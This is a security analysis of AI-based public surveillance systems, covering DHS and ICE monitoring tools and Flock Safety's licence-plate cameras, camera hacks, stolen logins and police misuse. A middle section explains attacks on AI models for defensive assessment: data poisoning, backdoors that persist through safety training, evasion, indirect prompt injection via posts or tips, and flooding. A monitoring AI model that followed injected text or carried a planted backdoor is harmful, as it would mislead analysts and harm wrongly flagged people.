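# Assessing the security and data integrity of AI-based public surveillance systems

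## How AI monitoring systems work and where they can be attacked

An AI monitoring system collects data about people from cameras, public posts, tips or government records and uses AI to search it, summarise it or raise alerts. Police forces, immigration agencies and intelligence services run these systems. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) describes how Chinese authorities combine cameras, facial recognition and social media monitoring to track dissidents, and can analyse the combined data in real time.

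The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), provides a fairly detailed public record by publishing an inventory of its unclassified AI uses. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, counted 238 entries in the version released in January 2026, at least 23 of which involve face matching or a related biometric. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), DHS classes 35 of its law enforcement uses as high-impact, meaning that officials rely on the output as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The inventory contains much less information on risk, and Hendrix found that the fields for impact assessment, monitoring and similar matters were more than 80 per cent empty.

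Security specialists judge a system by three aims. Confidentiality means that only permitted people see the data, integrity means that the data are correct and unaltered, and availability means that the system works when needed. In a monitoring system, each aim matters to both the operator (the agency that runs it) and the people it records, but their interests often differ. For example, a driver who dislikes cameras may welcome an outage that disrupts the operator's work. A wrong entry may send the operator's staff on a wasted trip, but it may also lead to the driver being held in a cell overnight.

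### What the systems do

Camera search is probably the most familiar use. A licence-plate reader is a roadside camera that photographs vehicles, turns their plates into text and stores the time and place. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* puts the number in the United States above 100,000, most of them from Flock Safety, whose software also lets an officer type a description, such as a green sedan with a flag sticker, and get back footage that seems to match. The system can also check each new record against an alert list of wanted plates, faces or names, which police often call a hot list.

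Social media monitoring applies the same idea to what people post. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises an investigation by the Christian Science Monitor and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center. ICE has authorised contractors to watch public posts in real time, on platforms from Facebook to Pinterest, for content it considers threatening to its staff, facilities or operations. The contractors may use facial recognition, locate users, search for deleted posts and write psychological profiles. They also sort posts as positive, neutral or negative towards the agency. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the government wanted daily summaries of "negative references to ICE".

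Commercial products can do much of this work. ICE bought one, Tangles, which detects faces in pictures and tries to identify them, scores the sentiment of posts and puts accounts on a watch list (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2026). Truthout reported a five-year, $5.7 million contract for another, Zignal Labs, whose pamphlet advertises analysis of more than 8 billion posts a day. A newer ICE contract, with the social media software company Hootsuite, covers visual recognition and historical data (Kimery, *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions*, 2026).

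Tip handling is mostly sorting. ICE's tip line uses a language model, a program that reads and writes text, to summarise each web tip and recommend a case category, according to DHS's inventory entry *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*.

Some surveillance tools match people to records that government agencies already hold. Another inventory entry, DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, describes ELITE, a tool that extracts addresses from rap sheets and warrants, which officers find slow to read. Hendrix, drawing on reporting by the news site 404 Media, adds that ELITE maps potential deportation targets, with a dossier and an address confidence score for each, and that some of its data come from the Department of Health and Human Services. Mobile Fortify compares a face or fingerprint with agency records. In one documented case, it misidentified the same woman twice during a raid,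 although ICE had called its results "definitive".

### Seven points on the path of one photograph

When a car passes a licence-plate reader, the *source* is the car, its plate and the camera; in other systems it could be a post, a tip or a form filled in by a clerk. *Transmission* carries the picture over a network to *storage*, a database that the operator or a supplier runs. A *model* turns the picture into a plate number and a description of the car. If the number is on the alert list, the system sends an *alert*, and a *user*, here an officer in a patrol car, decides how to respond. An *outside partner*, such as another police force, a federal agency or a contractor, may search the same data. Engadget notes that police in Texas can search footage from Massachusetts, and Hendrix describes Mobile Fortify as a system that Customs and Border Protection operates and ICE accesses.

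Each of the seven points can fail on each of the three aims, with different results for the two parties.

| Point | Confidentiality lost | Integrity lost | Availability lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Strangers watch a live feed. The operator gives away what its cameras cover; passers-by lose their privacy. | A copied plate enters the record. The operator follows a false trail; the real owner faces a stop. | A dead camera leaves a gap. The operator misses a wanted car; an innocent driver loses a record that could have cleared them. |
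| Transmission | An eavesdropper collects sightings and the operator may never notice; drivers' routes leak. | Someone alters a record on its way. The operator stores a sighting that never happened; the driver has to disprove it. | Records arrive late. The operator reacts too late; a missing person goes further from help. |
| Storage | A thief takes months of movements at once. Investigations leak; so do people's homes, workplaces and clinic visits. | Someone edits or deletes records. The operator's evidence may fail in court; a person acquires a false history. | Searches fail in an emergency; a defendant cannot obtain footage. |
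| Model | Crafted queries draw out data the model learned or can reach. The operator exposes its sources; people lose control of personal details. | A wrong plate, face or summary misleads the operator at every later step; one person answers for another. | The operator returns to manual review; urgent reports about people in danger wait in the queue. |
| Alert | A leaked alert list warns the operator's suspects and shames everyone else on it. | Officers stop the wrong car and let the right one pass; the wrong driver meets armed police. | Alerts fail, or so many arrive that officers ignore them; a victim waits. |
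| User | A prying officer or a stolen login defeats the operator's controls; a stalker learns where someone sleeps. | An officer takes a lead for a fact. The operator owns a bad arrest; the person suffers it. | Staff cannot log in; nobody can correct a person's record. |
| Outside partner | Copies leave the operator's control; people's data serve purposes they never heard of. | A partner supplies a stale record. The operator acts on it; the person has two agencies to convince. | The link breaks and the operator works without the partner's data; a correction does not reach the partner. |

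Errors in source data carry through the rest of a surveillance system, even when the later stages are secure. If license plate data is false at the source, encryption protects the false data in transit, the database stores it securely, and the alert goes out on time. The system would therefore pass a test that covered only the network and servers. Similarly, a figure such as ELITE's confidence score can be no more reliable than the records it is based on.

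Much therefore depends on how much weight the user gives the output. DHS presumed ELITE to be high-impact, then determined that it was not, reasoning that its outputs are not a principal basis for decisions. Hendrix disputes this because the tool helps officers choose which neighbourhoods to raid. The dispute matters for security as well as civil rights, because if officers treat a lead as confirmed, no further check will catch a corrupted address.

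People recorded by these systems can rarely catch errors in their records themselves. According to an August 2025 privacy assessment cited by Maxwell, ICE will not notify people whose posts it collects. In June 2026, two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a New York content creator, at a polling site where she was working and gave her a written warning over a post that identified an ICE agent. DHS later alleged that she had published the agent's home address. She denies this and has had to file a public records request to see the evidence.

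### Four kinds of failure

In a *break-in from outside*, the kind of attack most people picture, someone gets into a camera, a server or an account without permission. The usual test is a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. One basic defence is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

*Misuse of valid access* occurs when someone authorized to use the system uses it improperly, such as an officer looking up a former partner or a supplier's employee browsing footage. Passwords don't prevent this because the person already has one. An audit log, which records who searched for what, when and for what stated reason, can help if someone reads it and the stated reasons are informative.

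In an attack by *deliberate false input*, a person deceives the system without entering it, by sending a false tip or showing a camera a plate that belongs to another car. Every login is in order and the audit log looks clean.

*Error without an attacker* covers misreadings, stale records and typing mistakes. Mobile Fortify's double misidentification appears to belong here, as there is no report that anyone tried to fool it. Security reviews can easily overlook these errors because no attacker causes them. The main American taxonomy of attacks on AI is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It excludes inaccuracy that arises outside adversarial use and leaves conventional cyberattacks to other taxonomies. It is strong on false input and on attacks that extract private data from a model,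 but an assessor who used nothing else would miss stolen passwords, snooping by officers and honest mistakes.

In practice, the causes of a security or data problem can be hard to tell apart. A break-in using an officer's stolen password appears in the audit log as an ordinary search by that officer. A wrong address on an enforcement map could come from an intruder's edit, a malicious employee, a spiteful tip or a clerk's mistake, and the officer who drives there can't tell which. Finding the cause requires tracing the data back through the system, which is possible only if each point kept a record of what it received.

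### Poisoning, evasion, prompt injection and flooding

Deliberate false input takes several forms, and an assessor can tell them apart by when they act and what access they need.

Data poisoning means planting false or crafted material in the data used to train a model or in the data the model consults as reference. It happens before the victim uses the system, sometimes long before. The attacker needs influence over part of that data, which can be easier to get than it sounds because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, in most cases no single entity controls all the data behind a large general-purpose model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker generally needs access twice, once to plant the backdoor and again to show the system the trigger. In between, the model can behave normally, so ordinary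 accuracy tests may not reveal the backdoor, and some backdoors have survived later safety training.

Agencies that buy their models inherit this problem. FedScoop reported that DHS's tip tool runs on commercial language models that were not trained on agency data. An attacker therefore cannot extract old tips from the models, but the agency depends on training data that someone else collected.

Evasion is changing an input, such as a face, a plate or a post, so that an unaltered model misreads it. It happens while the system is in use, and the attacker needs to control only the input. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered stop signs that a vision model classified as speed limit signs, and glasses that led a system to misidentify the people wearing them. Knowing more about the model helps the attacker. In a *white-box* attack, they know its design and training data. In a *black-box* attack,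 they know almost nothing about it and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Assessors study white-box attacks to learn the worst that could happen, but black-box attacks are more practical for an outsider.

Prompt injection is text placed in material that a language model reads, which the model treats as an instruction instead of data. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this to the design of these models, which combines the data and instruction channels, so the system has no firm boundary between an analyst's request and a sentence in the post under review. In *direct* injection, the attacker is the model's user. *Indirect* injection matters more for monitoring because the attacker is a third party who controls something the model will read, such as a web page, a post or a tip, and the user is often the one harmed. Researchers have used indirect injection to make systems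 write false summaries, hide particular sources, stop using a tool or leak data they could access.

The two categories overlap when a model looks things up in a reference collection. Planting a document there counts as poisoning under the definition above, while Vassilev and colleagues classify it as indirect prompt injection. The timing matters more than the label, because an attacker can add the document after training has finished, and it stays until someone removes it.

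Flooding means sending so much material that the system or its staff cannot keep up. It happens while the system is in use, and the attacker only needs to be able to submit material. Because flooding targets availability, it can work even if the model processes every item correctly. An energy-latency attack is similar, but it uses inputs crafted to make the model do far more computation than usual, so the attacker needs fewer of them.

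Defences exist against all of these attacks, but none offers the kind of guarantee that good encryption does. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable security proofs, and that most countermeasures have only experimental support. Recognising a manipulated input is as hard as building a model that resists it. For prompt injection, they suggest that designers assume some attacks will succeed and limit what a model exposed to untrusted text can do.

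### Who attacks, and why

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want, what access they have and which routes they could take. For a monitoring system, these are many and varied.

Foreign states have money and patience, and they tend to want lasting, undetected access. Storage and transmission are their best targets, since one intrusion there reveals the movements of a whole city or shows whom a rival's police are watching. They could also work through a supplier, well before the agency signs a contract.

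Criminals often need only a stolen login to take data they can sell, hold the system to ransom, or find out whether they are on the alert list.

Activists are harder to classify. Some look for flaws to publish, which can make the system safer, while others want to obstruct it, for instance by flooding a tip line. Their motives don't reliably predict the effects of their actions. Vassilev and colleagues mention data-poisoning tools that developers built to help artists protect their copyright, and warn that the same tools could do harm if other people used them.

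Insiders already have the access that other attackers must gain. They include officers, analysts, contractors and suppliers' staff. In ICE's social media programme, contractors collect the data themselves.

The remaining attackers may never access a computer on the operator's network. A person trying to avoid detection needs the system to fail only once, at one camera or on one post, so evasion is the natural method. Someone who wants another person wrongly flagged, such as a bitter former partner or a business rival, can attempt it by sending a false tip, which takes no technical skill. False tips are probably the easiest attack to overlook, because they harm a third party while the operator records one more tip processed and one more lead produced.

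### Input that anyone can write

In an ordinary police database, only people with accounts can add records. The operator can vet these people, log what they enter and close the account of anyone who lies. This control over who can add records is the main protection of the data's integrity, and people who secure systems usually assume it is in place.

A system that reads public posts lacks that protection. Anyone with an internet connection can write to its input for free, from anywhere, under any name and as often as they like. Every attacker listed above can therefore use adversarial posting, which means publishing posts or sending tips to mislead, overload or steer a monitoring system that reads them. Other sources are also exposed, but they are harder to attack. Fooling a camera requires a physical object in the right place, and corrupting a government record requires a clerk, a forged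 form or an intruder.

Public posts were unreliable evidence even before anyone tried to corrupt them. Just Security's *Advances in AI Increase Risks of Government Social Media Monitoring*, written under the Biden administration, cites a 2018 MIT study that found false political news was 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than true news. It also describes a 2021 review by DHS lawyers, who concluded that agents collecting online material on general threats had produced "information of limited value". Bots and fake accounts made posts even less reliable, and generative AI has made both cheaper to create.

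The same article criticizes older monitoring tools for relying on keywords, which cannot distinguish a threat from a conversation about a video game. Language models are more accurate because they interpret context far better. However, they can also follow instructions written in a post, which a keyword filter cannot do. An agency that replaces a keyword filter with a language model gets fewer false alerts but risks prompt injection from any account on the platform.

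The volume of posts makes checking harder. Zignal Labs advertises 8 billion posts a day, and at that volume people can look only at what the software selects, so an attacker who influences the selection also decides what analysts never see. Deleting a planted post does not reliably undo it, since ICE's contractors may search for deleted posts. According to Maxwell, ICE also expects its contractors to file reports even when there is no activity to describe. A planted post has the least competition on days with little activity.

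The system exists to read what strangers write, so the operator cannot fix this by closing the input. Protection has to come later, through limits on what the model may do and rules on how much independent evidence an officer needs before acting on an alert.

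## Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras: flaws in devices and logins

Flock Safety runs the largest network of licence-plate readers in the United States, and in 2025 and 2026 outsiders found several ways to reach its data. Some took cameras apart, others opened live camera feeds that needed no password, and thieves stole police officers' logins. None of these methods requires breaking into Flock's cloud, the central store that holds the records from its cameras. Flock's usual response is that nobody has ever compromised the cloud, which may well be true.

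### What the network holds and who can search it

The US privacy group EPIC (2026) put Flock's network at more than 80,000 cameras in 49 states, under contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies. Businesses and homeowners' associations are also customers. The cameras scan vehicles billions of times each month, according to a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi (Wyden, 2025).

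When a car passes, the camera takes a burst of pictures, crops the useful frames and uploads them over a mobile connection. Flock's servers, rather than the camera, appear to read the plate and identify the make, model and colour, according to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026). Each camera therefore holds recent pictures of one stretch of road, and the servers hold a searchable history of every road in the network.

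The agency that pays for a camera can share its records with other agencies it names. It can also join the National Lookup Tool, which shares them with every other member. About 75 per cent of Flock's law enforcement customers had joined by August 2025. Wyden suggests that they joined because Flock offers nationwide searches only to agencies that share their own data.

*Hackers Stole Flock’s Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 organisations, including colleges and airports, could search the records of Alpharetta, Georgia. *The Unblinking Network* (Hinds) describes a single search by a Texas deputy in May 2025 that covered 6,809 networks and 83,345 cameras. In a letter to Flock three months later, Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025) cited press reports of a Texas search on that scale.

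A city may not know how widely it is sharing its camera data. In Mountain View, California, an internal audit found that Flock had enabled a nationwide search setting without the police department's permission, according to Ban the Cams' *Mountain View officials allege federal, state agencies accessed Flock camera data* (2026), published on a campaign site. Federal bodies, including the firearms agency ATF, had gained access. A statewide setting had also opened 29 of the city's 30 cameras to other California agencies. These outside agencies did not have to break in to search records that the city thought it controlled.

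### Jon Gaines's research

Constantin (2026) reports in *Why just destroy them* that Jon Gaines, a security researcher, studied the inner workings of a Flock reader in 2025 and found weaknesses that could give an attacker root access, meaning full control of the device's software. According to the security blog SimeonOnSecurity, the white paper Gaines published that November contains 51 findings, covering Flock's gunshot detectors and processing boxes as well as its plate readers. The findings include passwords built into the software, unencrypted data, exposed ports and outdated software.

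Flock Safety (2025) did not deny the flaws, but replied that exploiting them would take physical access to a device and "intimate knowledge of internal device hardware", and that customers needed to do nothing. In *Flock Safety Cybersecurity*, the company's security chief, Chris Castaldo (2026), called the findings legitimate but of low severity, with a risk to customers or their data "near zero". He said Flock's own teams had already found every flaw, and had either fixed it or scheduled a fix for 2025. He also objected that no customer had ever used the camera Gaines examined, and that Gaines had kept it from connecting to Flock's cloud, where it would have picked up updates that fixed known issues.

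Critics dispute much of this. *Has Flock Been Hacked?* (van Pelt, 2026) quotes Gaines's report as saying that Flock had not confirmed a fix for any of the issues nine months after Gaines first reported them. Flock said it had registered the relevant flaws in CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws, but van Pelt found only four entries. *Trust Me, Bro*, also published by Have I Been Flocked, points out that Castaldo names no scale for "low severity". Under the US Justice Department's framework, which governs much of the data, many of the findings would rate as high severity.

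Castaldo's objection about the test camera is reasonable, because a flaw in a unit that has never received an update may not exist in the cameras on the street. The obvious check was to examine a camera that had been working on a real road, and somebody did this in September 2026.

### The camera that stegan0gram copied

A group calling itself stegan0gram pulled down a Flock camera above a roadway and copied nearly all of the camera's data. The group gave the files to the news site 404 Media and to Distributed Denial of Secrets, a transparency nonprofit, which passed them to WIRED. WIRED and 404 Media published a joint investigation on 16 September 2026.

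The hackers found several unencrypted areas in the camera's storage. One held an encryption key that unlocked another area with recorded media. There they found 27,321 silent video clips, each lasting one to two seconds, for a total of roughly seven and a half to fifteen hours of passing traffic. Much of the camera's most sensitive storage stayed encrypted, and neither the hackers nor the journalists could read it.

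The camera's logs covered about 21 days, spread over several periods. In that time it photographed 50,200 vehicles, or roughly 2,400 a day, and generated about 1.6 million images. A typical vehicle triggered 28 images, and some triggered more than 100.

Sources differ on what the 1.6 million figure refers to. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy*, reports that the hackers extracted that many images. According to TechSpot's more detailed account, the camera's logs show that it generated that many. The hackers obtained the logs and whatever media were still on the device, which amounted to considerably fewer images than the camera had taken.

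The files also showed how the software behaves. It detects people and bicycles as well as vehicles. The journalists' tests on the clips found people in 11 of them, all riding motorcycles, and no evidence of active facial recognition. The plate detector sometimes mistook other things for plates, including an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag. The logs also contained more than 27,000 errors from attempts to save full-resolution images when the storage was full, along with tens of thousands of related errors, crashes and reboots. The hackers did not cause these failures of integrity and availability. Before treating a missing sighting as evidence that a car never passed, an agency would need to know how often the camera failed to save an image.

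### Why the key defeated the encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and guessing a modern key would take too long to be practical. A thief who copies a well-encrypted disk therefore needs the key to read the data. If the key is stored in a readable part of the same disk, the thief copies both and can decrypt the data, however strong the encryption is.

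This is an easy mistake to make in a roadside camera. Unlike a laptop, which can require a password before it unlocks anything, the camera has to restart by itself after a power cut, so it needs some way to access its own key without human help.

Designers have better options than leaving the key in a file. They can keep it in a separate security chip that uses the key without revealing it. They can also encrypt the pictures with a key that cannot decrypt them, and keep the decryption key on the company's servers. The camera could then store pictures that it could not reopen. The simplest defence is to delete the pictures as soon as the server has them.

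Flock had told Gaines that images stay on a device only briefly after upload, so physical access would not expose captured footage. The 27,321 clips are hard to reconcile with that statement. It might still be true if read narrowly, since the clips were separate from the high-resolution stills and the wording does not cover clips that the camera never uploaded. Even then, physical access could expose the people in the clips.

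The argument that attackers need physical access is stronger, though this need limits the scale of an attack more than its likelihood. Flock's cameras stand beside public roads, and Cox describes people tearing them down around the country, with several arrests. One police department put up a 3D-printed decoy to catch vandals. But someone has to climb up and take each camera, and the theft leaves an empty pole. Each camera yields only a few weeks of traffic data from one spot, so nobody could assemble a national record of movements this way.

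The other barrier, knowledge of the hardware, may not last. The hackers told 404 Media they were publishing details of their method, hoping others would copy them. Following a published method takes much less skill than developing one.

Castaldo's objection to Gaines's camera does not apply to this one, which had weeks of real traffic in its logs. Flock gave a different and rather thin reply to the September report, warning that removing or tampering with its cameras is illegal. It also said it had received no report through its disclosure process and lacked the detail to assess the claims.

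### Camera feeds open to the internet

In December 2025, 404 Media reported that anyone could watch live video from some Flock cameras in a web browser. The livestreams and administration pages of at least 60 cameras were accessible online without a login, according to hapticpaper's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* (2025), a summary of the report dated 22 December.

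Later accounts disagree about the date. SimeonOnSecurity's timeline puts the discovery in January 2026, and Castaldo dates a video about the exposure to the same month. The report itself appeared in December. The incident entry in OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025) lists coverage by The Verge on 23 December and by the Denver station 9NEWS a day later. The confusion may come partly from Schneier's *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* (2026), a blog post of 2 January that quotes the December story at length. Flock refers only to "a small number" of cameras. The figure of 60 is a minimum, because it counts only the cameras the reporters knew about.

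These were Condor cameras, a different product from the plate readers. A Condor can turn, tilt and zoom, and Flock markets it for recording and tracking people. The reporters watched one zoom in on a woman walking her dog and another film children on a swing set. They saw a man rollerblade down a path in Brookhaven, Georgia, and appear minutes later on a second exposed camera. The picture was sharp enough to show that he was watching rollerblading videos on his phone.

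Castaldo argues that a viewer would see "nothing more than what you'd see standing directly under the camera", but that applies only to a single moment at a single camera. A person standing in the street cannot zoom in from a distance unnoticed, watch from another state, or look back through the past month. The exposed pages reportedly let visitors download up to 30 days of archived footage, which a stalker could use to learn when a particular woman usually walks her dog.

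Sources disagree on whether outsiders could also change anything. The Auto Wire's *Flock Safety Exposese Live Police Camera Feeds in Data Breach* states that they could delete video, while Castaldo says there was no way to control the cameras, or to delete or modify recordings. Viewing alone would be a serious loss of privacy, but if outsiders could also delete video, a gap in the footage from those weeks might mean either that nothing happened or that someone removed it, which would matter a great deal in court. A city with one of these cameras should ask for the device's own records and have someone independent test the old interface.

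Castaldo attributes the exposure to a change made by one of Flock's mobile carriers. Flock's devices normally reach its servers over a private mobile network, but in 2025 the carrier moved some Condor cameras onto the public network that ordinary phones use. This exposed a diagnostic page meant for technicians, and search services that constantly scan the internet then listed the cameras. Flock worked with the carrier to correct the settings, built a way to detect such a change, and added a username and password to the page.

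As that last fix shows, the flaw was that the page had no login of its own. Flock relied on the private network to keep strangers out, so a single mistake by the carrier removed the only barrier. An ordinary password would have kept strangers out despite that mistake. The case also shows the limits of Flock's reply to Gaines, because people who had never been near these cameras could watch their feeds.

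### Stolen police logins

A police login can reach most of the network, while a stolen camera or an open feed shows only a few places. In their letter of 3 November 2025, Wyden and Krishnamoorthi asked the FTC to investigate Flock for what they called negligent cybersecurity. Their main complaint was that Flock offered multi-factor authentication but did not require it, which the company had confirmed to Congress that October.

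A stolen password alone could therefore open an account. Congressional staff searched a public tool from the security company Hudson Rock and found stolen passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts. The tool documents accounts compromised by infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords from an infected computer. The security researcher Benn Jordan also gave the staff a screenshot from a Russian-language crime forum where Flock accounts appeared to be for sale. 404 Media's *Flock Logins Exposed In Malware Infections* reports finding logins belonging to government users in such infections.

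This evidence shows that logins were exposed, but does not yet show that data was stolen from the database. A password stolen by malware may be out of date, its account may have required a second login check, and a forum seller may be lying. The letter does not identify any search that a criminal ran with one of the 35 passwords, but such a search would be hard to spot because it would look like the officer's own.

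The letter does document people using a login that was not theirs. A Drug Enforcement Administration officer ran several searches through the account of a detective in Palos Heights, Illinois. The detective confirmed that members of their joint task force commonly used his login. The department turned on multi-factor authentication only after a 404 Media reporter had identified the sharing. No outsider was involved, but the log listed the detective as the person who ran the officer's searches, so it was no longer a reliable record of who had searched for whom. Multi-factor authentication would not have made sharing impossible, since the detective could have approved each new login, but he would have had to do so knowingly.

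Flock replied that only around 3 per cent of its law enforcement customers did not use multi-factor authentication. On a base of 5,000 agencies, that is about 150. If those agencies had joined the National Lookup Tool at the same rate as the rest, more than 100 of them had accounts that a thief could use to search nationwide with only a stolen password. Even a small percentage is a risk, because a thief needs only one such account to search the records of other agencies, including those that use multi-factor authentication.

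For the second login check, Flock supported codes sent by text message, which a criminal can intercept or trick an officer into typing on a fake page. Wyden and Krishnamoorthi wanted Flock to support and require phishing-resistant methods, which US federal agencies must use. Their legal argument to the FTC was that it had already treated a failure to require multi-factor authentication as an unfair business practice in at least four cases, against Uber, Chegg, Drizly and Blackbaud.

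### What "never compromised" covers

Flock Safety tells customers in a fact sheet that its cameras are not connected to each other, that nobody can reach the cloud through a camera, and that its cloud storage "has never been compromised". The September evidence is consistent with these claims. TechSpot and the outside expert whom Sinkewicz interviewed both treat the stegan0gram case as a compromise of one device, not a breach of the cloud. Headlines that conflate the two overstate what happened.

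The same fact sheet says that all customer data are encrypted at rest (while in storage). This was only technically true of the clips on the stegan0gram camera, because the key was on the camera too.

Flock's statement also concerns reading data from the cloud, which is a separate risk from someone adding false data to it. A camera has to identify itself to the servers before it can upload, so an assessor should check whether someone with a stolen camera could upload false sightings that appear to come from it, and how quickly Flock blocks a missing camera.

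Flock's statement does not cover stolen logins. Someone who signs in with an officer's password can read the central store without compromising it in Flock's sense, because the system is working as designed. Flock also says it keeps no centralised database across customers. That may be how it organises the records, but the separation makes little practical difference when one query can search thousands of agencies' data.

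Flock also says that no attacker has ever accessed customer data, but this claim depends on how a contract defines the term. Van Pelt quotes a standard contract in which "Customer Data" excludes the raw footage that the cameras capture, so strangers could watch a live feed without accessing customer data as that contract defines it. The contract that the city of Cedar Rapids described to researchers includes footage. The same open camera could therefore count as a breach in one city but not in another. An agency should check the definition in its own contract before relying on Flock's claim.

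The statement also does not cover the company's other systems. Flock Safety disclosed in a notice to customers that someone had gained unauthorised access to its data in Salesforce, a customer management service, through an outside integration. The data included names, work contact details, some camera locations and the text of support requests. Flock said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed its customers' information, and that the intrusion did not reach its production platforms. Drivers' movements were not at stake, but a list of customers, their contacts and their technical problems would still help someone write a convincing fake email to a police department.

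### The Bishop Fox test

Flock's best evidence is its yearly penetration test. The security firm Bishop Fox carried out the 2026 test between 12 January and 27 March, with full access to Flock's source code and system designs. It examined the cameras, gunshot detectors, software, mobile apps and cloud. The scope was broad, and testers who have the code can usually find more than an outsider could in the same time.

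*Flock Security Testing 2026* (Castaldo, 2026) reports 36 issues, 24 of them fixed and independently confirmed. Its breakdown by severity does not quite match those totals.

| Severity | Found | Fixed | Still open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Medium | 16 | 13 | 3, two of them partly fixed |
| Low | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum of the listed findings | 28 | 25 | 3 |
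| Totals that Flock announced | 36 | 24 | 12 |

Eight findings have no stated severity. They may be minor observations, which testers often leave unrated, and the extra fix may be one that Bishop Fox had not yet confirmed. Customers can check by downloading the full report and the retest, but the public has only a summary written by the company that paid for the test.

The medium-severity finding that Flock has left open is that its first-generation Falcon cameras run Android 8.1, an old operating system. Flock decided not to replace the hardware and writes its own security patches instead. This can work, but only if Flock notices every relevant flaw and keeps paying engineers to fix them for as long as the cameras are in use. A city with Falcon cameras could reasonably ask for an end date.

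The published scope does not mention how police departments manage their passwords, which agencies can search whose records, or what contractors can see. Weaknesses in these areas led to the Palos Heights and Mountain View cases, so a flawless result from Bishop Fox would not have prevented either one.

### Changes since, and the No FLOCK Act

Flock's main change to the devices is adding Secure Boot to its older plate readers. Each time a camera starts, it checks that its software carries a trusted digital signature before running it. Castaldo announced the change on 22 September, six days after the stegan0gram story, as the fix for a reported flaw that let thieves read "the limited number of images" on a stolen camera.

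Secure Boot stops a thief from running altered software on the camera, which closes an important route to the files, but it does not by itself encrypt them. Anyone who can copy the storage directly can still read the recordings if it contains a readable key. Castaldo's announcement does not mention the key, so customers should ask where it is now and how long clips stay on the device.

Flock also now lets cities block outside searches tied to immigration, Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported in August. How well this works will depend partly on officers giving honest reasons for their searches, but some have typed nonsense or searched for former partners. In October the US cybersecurity agency CISA authorised Flock to issue its own entries in the CVE catalogue, according to a headline on Flock Safety's website. This could speed up disclosure, but it also gives the company more say over which of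 its flaws get an entry, which van Pelt had complained about.

Two members of Congress announced the No FLOCK Act on 16 September 2026, the day the stegan0gram investigation appeared. The act, still a proposal, would tie states' federal highway funding to limits on licence-plate readers. *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026) describes two more bills from the following weeks. Republican Senator Josh Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act would strengthen safeguards for AI-enabled cameras. The Ban Flock Act, from Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would bar the federal government from using the readers and withhold federal funding from states that deploy them. By 10 November, Focal News' *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026) counted at least nine bills, and a federal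 judge had ruled in October that the technology amounts to a dragnet surveillance system.

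## Police misuse of licence-plate searches

An officer with a valid login who looks up a former partner's car breaches confidentiality, because officers may use the data only for police work. The officer can be disciplined or prosecuted afterwards, but a security assessor also needs to know how many such searches a system allows before somebody notices, and who is likely to notice.

### What the Institute for Justice counts

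*The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), from the Institute for Justice, is the fullest public list of cases involving misuse of automated licence-plate readers (ALPRs). The institute is a US public interest law firm that represents residents suing Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California, over their cameras, so it is not a neutral source. Its staff collect incidents from media reports and public records. They count only incidents involving fixed, always-on readers, which excludes readers on police cars and cameras for speeding, red lights and tolls. The database listed 197 incidents in early September 2026 and 279 by mid-October.

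Each incident has one of four labels. *Stalking* means tracking a romantic partner, a rival or a relative. *Non-law-enforcement use* covers other personal searches, including many where the department has not said what the officer did. *Other misuse* includes policy breaches and unauthorised data sharing. *Error* covers misread plates and misunderstood data, which often lead to wrongful stops. About 30 of the September entries are errors, so the total is not a count of dishonest officers.

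Most of the entries describe allegations or charges, and only a few cases have reached a verdict. In California, a jury convicted a former deputy, Alexander Vanny, on ten charges that included stalking and unauthorised access to electronic data, and he received a six-year sentence in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In Idaho, a sheriff searched for his wife's vehicle hundreds of times, but the state's attorney general concluded that he had committed no crime. A count of convictions would therefore depend partly on each state's laws.

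Nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from this list. A rate would require the number of searches or officers in the same places over the same period, and entries that all count the same thing. Eight suspended officers in DeKalb County, Georgia, make up eight entries, while more than 1.6 million out-of-state searches of San Francisco's data make up one. The list also has more entries from places where people look for misuse. Georgia has about 3 per cent of the US population but roughly a third of the September entries. Its officers may behave worse than others, but prosecutors there also charge a specific offence of misusing a licence-plate reader, and several departments have audited their logs.

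Newspaper counts have the same weakness. By early August the Washington Post had found at least 50 officers accused or charged, 46 of them in cases involving Flock, according to TechSpot's *Dozens of police officers accused of using license plate cameras* (2026). Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026) quotes the Post's figure from late September, at least 100 police employees. Misuse is unlikely to have doubled in seven weeks, so the count probably rose because more people were reading the logs.

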